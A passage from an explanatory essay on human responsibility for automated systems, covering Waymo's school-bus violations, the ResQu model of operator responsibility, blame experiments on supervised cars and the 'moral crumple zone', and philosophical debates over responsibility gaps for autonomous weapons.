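The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus incidents involving Waymo cars. Its lawyer complained that five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo described its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one of the 19, the car set off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). By January the district had counted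 24 incidents, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

A later incident had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for an oncoming school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

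The car sent the assistant a factual question and applied its own rule to the answer, so the assistant did not override it in the usual sense. But the answer had the same effect as a positive override, without the warning or the second person that Arkin's design would require. The NTSB's preliminary account does not cover how clearly the assistant could see the bus or how long they had to answer. Those details would affect how fault is divided between the assistant and Waymo, which designed the question and the screen. Correcting the rule about obstructing buses could not have prevented this incident.

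In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. NHTSA will examine the incidents' causes and has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but police don't cite every violation.

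When a fault in the rules will take time to fix, the company can restrict where the robot works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in Waymo's cars, which might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. NHTSA noted that Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it developed a permanent remedy. Austin's lawyer had asked for a similar restriction, which would have kept Waymo's cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. Once a company knows about a fault, it can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and it has to justify keeping the robot in places where the fault matters.

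### What a wrong rule does to an override

Whether an operator ought to override depends on whether the robot's verdict is right:

| Robot's verdict | If the operator does nothing | If the operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly forbids the action | The robot prevents the harm | The operator brings about the harm |
| Wrongly forbids the action | A needed action doesn't happen | The operator corrects the mistake |
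| Rightly allows the action | The robot does its job | The operator stops something useful |
| Wrongly allows the action | The robot does harm, and the operator seems to have let it | The operator prevents the harm |

The operator with the ten-year-old map is in the second row, where the positive override is right, while an operator at a real cemetery is in the first. Both see the same refusal on the screen, and both may be equally sure that the robot is wrong.

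Even an operator with good judgement may not be able to tell the robot's wrong refusals from its correct ones. Suppose a robot refuses 100 attacks and is wrong about 10 of them. An operator who judges correctly four times out of five would object to 8 of the 10 wrong refusals, but also to 18 of the 90 correct ones. If the operator overrode the robot at every disagreement, 18 of the 26 overrides would be mistakes. This is a reason to judge an override by what the operator knew as well as by how it turned out. An operator who has seen that the robot's map is out of date has evidence of a particular fault, while one who merely disagrees with the robot is probably wrong, even if the override happens to turn out well.

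The last row, where a robot wrongly allows an action, is harder on operators. The robot's deficiency may go back years and involve dozens of people, while the operator's failure to press stop happens in seconds, often on camera. Investigators could easily count Vasquez's downward glances on video, but no video could show the missing rule for jaywalkers. Investigators who start with the video will tend to find the operator's fault first, so they should also ask what information the robot gave the operator. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for an operator relying on it to react. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, but the information in front of them supported the mistake, and they could be blamed for trusting the machine only if they had a reason to doubt it.

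## How much control the operator has, and how people assign blame

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have developed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a result when that person makes the final decision but depends on a machine for information, as the Patriot crews did. Psychologists have separately measured how much people blame someone in that position, and the blame doesn't always match the person's calculated contribution.

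### The ResQu model

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that the machine's behaviour doesn't already determine. The general formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the machine finally carry out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends on the probability p of each possible result:

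H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The slash means "given". The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know everything the machine has measured, concluded and selected. In the model, that uncertainty can only come from the human.

Many systems are simpler. The machine gives a verdict, Y, such as "target" or "not a target", and the operator makes the final choice, X. The formula then becomes:

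Resp(X) = H(X/Y) ÷ H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X)

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the verdict and the choice taken together. (Some of the researchers' later papers misprint H(Y) here as H(X).)

Suppose a machine examines 100 vehicles and recommends attacking 50 of them. The table shows four operators with invented figures:

| Operator | Attacks when the machine recommends it (out of 50) | Attacks when the machine advises against it (out of 50) | H(X/Y) | Responsibility |
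|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Usually follows it | 45 | 5 | 0.469 | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 1 | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Each operator attacks 50 vehicles, so H(X) is 1 bit in every row, as is H(Y). For the operator who usually follows the machine, the four combinations of verdict and choice have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so H(X,Y) is 1.469 bits. Subtracting H(Y) leaves 0.469 bits, or 47% of H(X).

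The operator who always follows the machine scores zero because anyone who knows the machine's verdict also knows the operator's choice. Wiring the machine directly to the trigger would have produced the same 100 results. The score means that the operator added nothing of their own to the decisions. They still caused 50 attacks in the ordinary sense, because they launched them and could have refused to.

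A responsibility score calculated from an operator's recorded behaviour can't show whether their contribution helped. An operator who decides by tossing a coin contributes nothing useful but scores 100%. One who reverses all 100 of the machine's verdicts scores zero, because the machine's verdict still predicts every choice. When Douer and Meyer predict how much responsibility an operator will have, they assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is, which excludes both cases.

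The model also averages over many decisions, while an inquiry usually concerns one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the approach with three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

### What the model predicts for weapons

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. The operator's share of responsibility depends mainly on the sensitivity of the weapon and the operator, meaning how well each can tell targets from other things. If the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, a rational operator's responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as high, responsibility is close to zero, even though the operator can override every classification. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is about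 40 to 60% if both are good at identifying targets and 60 to 80% if both are poor at it.

Differences in values between the designers and the operator also matter. Suppose the designers worry mostly about missing an enemy, while the operator worries mostly about killing civilians. The operator should rely less on the machine's classifications, even if the machine is better at telling enemies from civilians. In one of the paper's examples, a machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share is under 10% when the designers and operator weigh mistakes similarly, and rises to between 40 and 50% when they weigh them very differently.

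The model gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop may be smaller than people think. However, the model does not account for time, which is often the difference between them. The operator at the cemetery had twenty seconds to press stop, but if the robot had needed approval, it would have waited for the operator's decision.

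They also argue that a person contributes much only by adding something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. A link to headquarters, which the Patriot battery did not have, would have been such a source, and so would the knowledge that a cemetery has moved.

### An alert in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a trial of the model in an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a full tank is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

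The operator can check whether the tank is empty by walking to it and climbing a ladder, which takes 15 minutes and costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about nine times out of ten.

Only about one sensor alert in 4,000 is false. Even if the operator remembers the tank as full when an alert arrives, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Obeying the alert then costs about 11 shekels on average, while checking costs about 748. A rational operator should therefore obey every alert. Under the model, that operator has zero responsibility for the ruined milk.

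In a questionnaire, the researchers described three incidents to five employees and asked how responsible the operator was. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator who responded thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility. The other four, a shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker, mostly thought the operator was fully responsible.

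In the third incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found the tank empty. Most employees thought the operator was right to check, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay. An operator in this factory could therefore be blamed for doubting the machine as well as for trusting it.

Five answers are only anecdotes, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation also leaves out a point in the managers' favor. In the first incident, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was away from the control room. The operator could have called the supervisor, which would probably have been much easier than climbing the ladder. The model treats obeying and checking in person as the only choices, so its result of zero depends partly on which options the researchers included.

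### Computed, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played the part of quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the ones that were probably defective, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed them how a machine had classified each rectangle.

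Each student worked with two machines, one that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87% of the time. The researchers varied the overlap between good and defective rectangles, so that some students could judge about as well as the worse machine and others about as well as the better one. They compared the responsibility the model computed for a rational person, the responsibility measured from each student's choices, and the students' own ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they had contributed.

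| Student's own accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Computed | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Most of the measured figures are fairly close to the computed ones. The exception is the group with poor accuracy and a good machine. These students should have followed the light nearly every time, but they relied on their own judgment too often. As a result, their measured responsibility was almost four times the computed figure, and they did worse than the machine would have done alone. Thirty other students did much the same in a second experiment, with a measured figure of 43%.

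The students who contributed less generally felt that they had contributed less, but this feeling depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had done.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 60 students worked in pairs, with one doing the task and the other sitting behind and watching. The two usually gave similar ratings of how much the person doing the task contributed. But the students doing the task tended to blame bad results on the machine more than on their own limitations, while the observers took too little account of what the machine could do. An investigator also judges from outside and may make the same mistake as the observers.

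### A robot that stops too often

Unlike most operators, the students saw the right answer after every decision. Operators also often work with machines that raise far more false alarms than real ones.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital delivery robot stops 1,000 times in a month because it detects an obstacle. In 950 cases the obstacle is a shadow or a reflection on a polished floor, and in 50 it is a person. A remote operator looks at the camera image and decides whether to order the robot to continue. Such an order is a positive override. The operator judges correctly nine times out of ten.

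| | Nothing in the way | A person in the way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator orders the robot on | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| Operator leaves it stopped | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

More than 99% of the overrides are correct. They keep medicine and meals moving, and if a hospital banned them, stopped robots would soon fill its corridors. In the other five cases, the operator sends the robot towards a person. If one of those five people breaks a hip, the log will record that the operator overrode a correct warning, and the operator will seem reckless unless investigators also consider the 855 correct overrides.

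An operator who overrode every stop without looking would still be right 95% of the time. This would avoid 950 needless stops but send the robot towards 50 people, so it would make sense only if hitting a person were no worse than 19 needless stops. That might be true of a light robot with a soft bumper, but not of a loaded trolley on a ward for frail patients.

Suppose engineers cut the needless stops from 950 to 50 a month and the robot still stops for every person. An operator with the same accuracy would make 50 overrides, and five of them, or one in ten, would be dangerous. The operator's record would look much worse, although the number of people in danger would be the same. In practice that number would probably fall, because someone who handles 100 stops a month can look at each one more carefully than someone who handles 1,000.

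The second student experiment included a machine of this kind. It caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones, so red lights were right only about half the time, while green lights were right 99% of the time. The students treated the red lights almost exactly as they should have but trusted the green lights far too little. They also thought this machine was much worse at telling good items from bad than one with fewer false alarms. The two were equally good at it, but Douer and Meyer had set this machine to flag items on weaker evidence. False alarms can therefore make people distrust a machine's all-clear even when they should believe it.

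### Relying on a machine and taking over from it

Operators can also show automation bias, which means trusting a machine too much and accepting its output without checking it properly. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, suggests that one cause is diffusion of responsibility. People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with colleagues, and this can also happen when they share it with a machine. If so, a signature or a warning screen might help by reminding operators that the decision is theirs.

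The student experiments showed the opposite problem. Students with poor accuracy and a good machine needed to trust it more, so general advice to "trust the machine less" could do harm. Operators need to know how often the machine is wrong in the kind of case they are looking at, and how often they are wrong themselves.

Taking over from a machine at short notice is harder than overruling its advice. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) review the research on cars in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. People who supervise a car for a long time lose track of the road and of what the car is doing, and they need time to catch up. Some pick up a phone, while others watch the road but let their minds wander because supervising is monotonous. Manufacturers' terms of use nevertheless require the driver to be ready to take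 control at any moment.

A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres a second, so if a driver needs five seconds to understand the scene, the car will travel more than 130 metres before they can make a sensible decision. A driver who grabs the wheel sooner may steer the wrong way.

Firlej and Taeihagh note that, under the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, a weapon should be designed to ask its operator for further input or end the attack if it can't complete the attack as the operator intended. This is easier for weapons than for cars, because a weapon that stops attacking is usually safe while it waits for an answer, whereas a car can't safely stop in the fast lane.

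### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises her examples from aviation, where pilots have been blamed for failures of highly automated aircraft while the automation has received little scrutiny.

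Air France Flight 447, an often-cited case, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who then had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of why pilots are blamed for such accidents: the main causes lie in the interaction between people and automation, and "there are no certifications that cover this". The autopilot did nothing that its certification counts as a malfunction, so only the pilot appears to have failed. The same paper warns that a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice could be in the same position. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous drug, people would blame the nurse for missing it.

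*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two reasons why the nearest operator attracts blame. The operator's failure to intervene is usually the most visible part of the accident, and the operator is often the easiest person to sue. The paper calls someone who is easiest to sue a "liability sink".

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) uses the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as its military example. According to the paper, the military punished personnel involved, but nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems of people and technology that had led to the attack. The paper distinguishes operators who understand what is happening but feel like cogs in a machine from operators who don't understand it at all. Either may suffer moral injury if society treats the harm as their personal failing.

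These cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. An operator may also deserve much of the blame. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator, but she had stopped watching the road. To test Elish's claim properly, researchers have to keep the accident the same and vary the person's role or how much control they had.

### Wrong interventions and missed ones

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one that drove and one that supervised and could take over, and either could be a human or a machine.

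In the stories with a wrong intervention, the main driver was on a safe course and the supervisor swerved into a pedestrian. In those with a missed intervention, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the supervisor did nothing. The first study had 786 participants, who rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The table combines the two ratings, using figures from the 2018 preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*.

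| Main driver | Supervisor | Supervisor's mistake | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | Wrong intervention | 87 | 16 |
| Machine | Human | Missed intervention | 73 | 57 |
| Human | Machine | Wrong intervention | 19 | 84 |
| Human | Machine | Missed intervention | 78 | 53 |

When the supervisor wrongly intervened, participants blamed the supervisor, whether human or machine. These two rows show no moral crumple zone, because the blame goes to whichever driver made the mistake.

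When the driver made a mistake and the supervisor failed to intervene, participants blamed the human more than the machine. This happened whether the human was driving or supervising, so having the last chance to act can't explain it. The machine driver also received less blame when its supervisor was human. When machines filled both roles, each scored about 68 for blame, but a machine driver with a human supervisor scored 57. This supports part of Elish's claim, but 57 is still a lot of blame, so the human didn't absorb all of it.

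The gap in blame between human and machine varied widely across the five studies. It was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two, and about 11 in the fourth, where 375 people read about the crash in a realistic newspaper article. The fifth study repeated the fourth with 2,000 people representative of the US population, and the gap fell to 2.6 points. Humans still got more blame in 82% of the demographic groups, but a difference that small would be hard to notice in any single case. Since the fourth and fifth studies used the same method, most of the drop probably came from the change in participants. The earlier participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

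*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found no such gap. It reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which the human and the machine both acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was human. It therefore looks doubtful that people generally favour machines over humans, and what they expect of each role may matter more.

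*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* offers some support for this. Its participants thought the supervisor of a supervised robot or AI deserved more punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They put more blame on the other people and organisations connected with the machine when it was autonomous. Calling a robot "supervised" may therefore be enough to move blame towards the supervisor, even if they do very little supervising.

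### Blame for what the operator could not prevent

Unlike Awad and colleagues, Beckers and colleagues varied how able the human was to prevent the crash, which is central to Elish's claim. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. The driver had been watching the road in one story and, in the other four, choosing a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

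Participants rated distracted drivers as less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but these ratings had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They rated a fully attentive driver only about ten points less responsible than a distracted one.

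Blaming a driver who decides to read the news is defensible, because the driver has chosen to become less able to take over. Participants equally blamed a driver whose mind wandered, which is harder to defend. They also didn't clearly distinguish between short and long distractions, but the study tested this poorly. As published, the daydreaming story meant to describe a long distraction mentions only "a few seconds".

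This is the best evidence for the moral crumple zone among these experiments, because participants blamed a driver who they thought had little chance of avoiding the crash. But it is only one study of hypothetical crashes, and participants may have considered the driver's duties under the law or the terms of use as well as moral blame.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more when they know the person could in theory have switched to manual control, even if the person never did. According to *The Illusion of Control*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, a manual mode also seems to reduce the blame that people give the manufacturer and the AI. One explanation is that a manual mode makes it easy to imagine the human preventing the accident.

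This gives manufacturers a bad incentive. A stop button that works only if the operator reacts within half a second would do little for safety but might still protect the manufacturer's reputation. Anyone who relies on an override as a safeguard should ask for evidence that operators can use it in time, such as results from realistic drills.

Machines can also help people escape blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* considers whether people might delegate a decision to an artificial agent to avoid punishment for it. This idea is compatible with Elish's because the two can apply to different people. A commander who hands a decision to a robot may escape blame, while the operator watching the screen receives it.

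### What blame encourages operators to do

In the first study by Awad and colleagues, a human supervisor scored 87 for a wrong intervention and 73 for a missed one. A supervisor who cared only about blame would have a reason to do nothing when in doubt. The preprint raises a similar worry that people might learn not to correct a machine's mistakes so that the machine takes the blame.

This may not apply to weapons. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment about a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Arkin's design lets one person stop an attack instantly, but an operator who expects to be blamed for cancelling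 may still hesitate. The people who review cancelled attacks would need to make clear that cancelling one by honest mistake won't end anyone's career.

Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car have made mistakes, and they suggest that national safety rules may be needed to compensate. Their experiments are weak evidence for that prediction. Participants read a short story alone and answered using sliders, whereas jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The researchers mention expert witnesses and careful instructions as possible remedies, but they think bias would still affect verdicts. If the gap among ordinary Americans is only 2.6 points, one good expert witness might reverse it.

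## Whether accepting responsibility in advance makes someone responsible

Experiments on blame show whom people hold responsible, and that isn't always the person who deserves it. An operator who typed a name to start a mission is easy to blame if somebody dies, but the blame may be unfair. The responsibility advisor was partly a reply to Matthias and Sparrow, who argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do.

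### Matthias and the machine that learns

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines, for which people already have a workable rule. The manual describes what the machine will do, and someone who uses the machine as directed accepts responsibility for the results. A person who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

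Machines that learn upset this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that would make it fair to hold them responsible for what it does.

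Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias doesn't expect people to give up such machines, because they do work that simpler ones can't, and concludes that morality and law will have to find a new way to deal with the harm.

Responsibility depends a lot on what people need to be able to predict. The manufacturer of a toy that changes how it moves couldn't have predicted that it would gallop, but could have predicted that it would sooner or later hit someone. Matthias thinks this kind of knowledge is too weak to settle who is responsible for an error, since errors can still happen even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance.

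### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an armed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
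2. Holding the programmers responsible would be unfair unless they were negligent, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. Holding the commander responsible would also be unfair, because the commander's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it.
4. Holding the weapon responsible would be pointless, because punishment requires suffering and, for the foreseeable future, machines won't be able to suffer.
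5. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

The requirement that someone be responsible is mainly a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The requirement is also practical, because courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

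The step about the commander is the hardest to accept. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, and an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible even for shells that land off target. But the weapons in Sparrow's argument would choose their own targets for their own reasons. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, whom a commander cannot fully control and who are too immature to punish. This comparison counts against the argument, because most people would put much of the blame for a child soldier's killings on the adult who armed the child.

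### Arkin's reply

Arkin and colleagues agree that someone must be answerable, but think that readable rules and explicit acceptance of responsibility at each step make this possible. They also object that Sparrow overlooks that the laws of war could be built into the robot. Armed forces already use weapons that attack with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and people don't generally consider these unethical.

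Arkin's group make an exception for anti-personnel mines, but they think people condemn mines because they are indiscriminate, not because nobody is responsible for them. Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. It may be easy to find out who laid a minefield, but that person never decided that a particular farmer should be killed. If Sparrow is right about mines, a signed form doesn't meet the objection, because the person who signed it still didn't decide who would be killed.

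Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, write that Arkin's proposal "misses the point". Sparrow asked about weapons that can reject their rules, and Arkin's group responded by designing one that can't. This is a fair criticism of the reply as philosophy, but an engineer could say that avoiding the problem is better than solving it. If one kind of robot leaves people answerable and another doesn't, that is a good reason to build the first kind. However, if the robot's perception system is learned, Matthias's worry about prediction still applies to that system, even if anyone can read the robot's rules.

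### What a signature adds

Lighting a candle counts as accepting responsibility because people know what candles do. An operator's signature could be judged by the same test. The operator relies on the advisor's screens instead of a manual, so signing counts as accepting responsibility only to the extent that the screens accurately describe what the robot will do.

Suppose an operator reads that the robot must attack enemy convoys, understands this and could refuse to launch it, but types their name to accept responsibility and launches it. If the robot then attacks a convoy, the operator is responsible, but would have been just as responsible without signing. The signature is useful mainly as evidence of what the operator knew.

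Suppose the robot recognises cemeteries by their headstones and bombs a burial ground that has none. The operator accepted the rule about cultural sites but had no way of discovering this fault. Signing didn't give the operator the missing knowledge or control, so it only identifies someone to punish. Much the same is true if the operator couldn't realistically have refused to sign, for example because refusing would have ended their career.

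Signing can still change what a person ought to do afterwards. A lifeguard who accepts a shift takes on duties that swimmers don't have, and deserves blame for sleeping while somebody drowns. An operator who agrees to watch a robot also deserves blame for wandering off. But the operator deserves that blame for breaking the promise, and making the promise would not be enough. Arkin and colleagues make a modest claim of this sort when they write that deliberately assuming responsibility "can at least help focus" its assignment.

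One person's signature also doesn't release anyone else from responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 remark to the US Congress that people who delegate responsibility still have it. A commander who gets an operator to sign for a badly tested robot has still chosen to send it out.

### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens accept that nobody can fairly blame the programmer or the machine for what a fully autonomous weapon does, and look for a human who is willing to take the blame. They propose a "blank check", in which someone of very high rank, such as a president or general, agrees in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. The signer needs no other causal connection to a particular killing. Officeholders would have to sign in exchange for the prestige of the office, and would also receive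 any praise for what the robots do.

The model for accepting responsibility in advance is a ship's captain, who answers for the officers' conduct as part of the job. Champagne and Tonkens admit that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but they think consent makes it fair. If someone forces the signer to agree, that person becomes responsible instead.

The proposal gives leaders a strong reason to test the robots thoroughly. If nobody is willing to sign, the robots should not be deployed. Champagne and Tonkens, who don't endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept the terms, and think the answers might be enough to halt development.

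The main difficulty is that people deserve blame only if they are at fault. A president who sends out the robots carelessly deserves blame whether or not they accepted responsibility in advance, but one who takes every reasonable precaution has done nothing blameworthy. Accepting responsibility in advance can't change that, just as people can't make themselves deserve hatred by volunteering for it.

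Champagne and Tonkens cite informed consent in medicine to support their case, but it doesn't show that accepting responsibility in advance makes someone responsible. A patient who accepts the risks of an operation may lose the right to complain if a complication occurs, but nobody thinks the patient is guilty of it.

It is also unclear how much control the signer would have. If signing is a condition of the job, a general makes one decision on taking office, possibly years before the robots do anything wrong. Letting the general decide before each mission would provide more control, but if a mission went ahead without the general's acceptance, nobody would be accountable, once again, for any harm it caused.

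A cynic could add that after one president is imprisoned, the next can accept responsibility in advance and the killing can resume. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people learn from disasters and would become less willing to accept that responsibility. This seems plausible where leaders expect courts to punish them, but less so where leaders control the courts.

A weaker kind of acceptance avoids most of these problems. A commander can promise to investigate what the robots do, explain it and apologise for it, without claiming to be guilty. People can take on this duty even after the harm has happened. Fulfilling it would give the relatives the explanation Sparrow says they are owed, though it might not give them anyone to punish.

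### Responsibility for taking a risk

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap to fill. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman emphasise that people decide which tasks to delegate to machines and who will answer for the results. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, makes a related case by defining control. A commander controls an outcome if three conditions hold:

- There is an order that the commander can give.
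- If the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a robot to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether the robot is there and able to bomb something, but not whether it bombs a particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would lead to a different attack or to none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Being unable to control which captive dies doesn't excuse the killer.

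A commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team has to justify taking the risk, but deserves blame only if the decision was reckless or negligent.

This is a good answer to Matthias because it shows that statistical knowledge can be enough to make someone answerable. If tests show that a robot misidentifies one target in 200, a commander who orders 200 attacks can't predict which will go wrong, but can know that there is about a 63% chance of at least one mistake, if the errors are independent. The answer depends on the commander knowing the error rate, so it is weaker if the manufacturer has concealed that rate.

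Himmelreich accepts that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the particular deaths. So two commanders who take the same risk are equally responsible, even if one's robot kills a family and the other's kills nobody. People who find this unacceptable could adopt a looser definition of control, or say that responsibility doesn't always require control. Those who believe in "moral luck", for example, think that how an action turns out can affect how responsible a person is for it.

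Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of the debate about AI follows older debates about responsibility. The random killer example supports this because it raises the same question without a robot that makes decisions.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. On this view, people must answer for harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

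If the lorry drives itself, many more people might owe an explanation, including programmers, testers, regulators, users and the designers of its screens. It is debatable whether all of them caused the death, since a tester who missed a rare fault, for example, contributed only indirectly. If all of them are answerable, each can tell the parents to ask somebody else. A signature could help by establishing who has to answer first, without implying that this person is the most to blame. Military organisations already have a way of dividing responsibility, and Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can solve the problem Sparrow describes.

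Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap, and treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of choices in which every option is terrible. That argument might appeal to a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator. It is less convincing in the cemetery case, where the commander would feel the relief and the mourner's family would get nothing from it.

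Some philosophers prefer to speak of four gaps, which call for different remedies:

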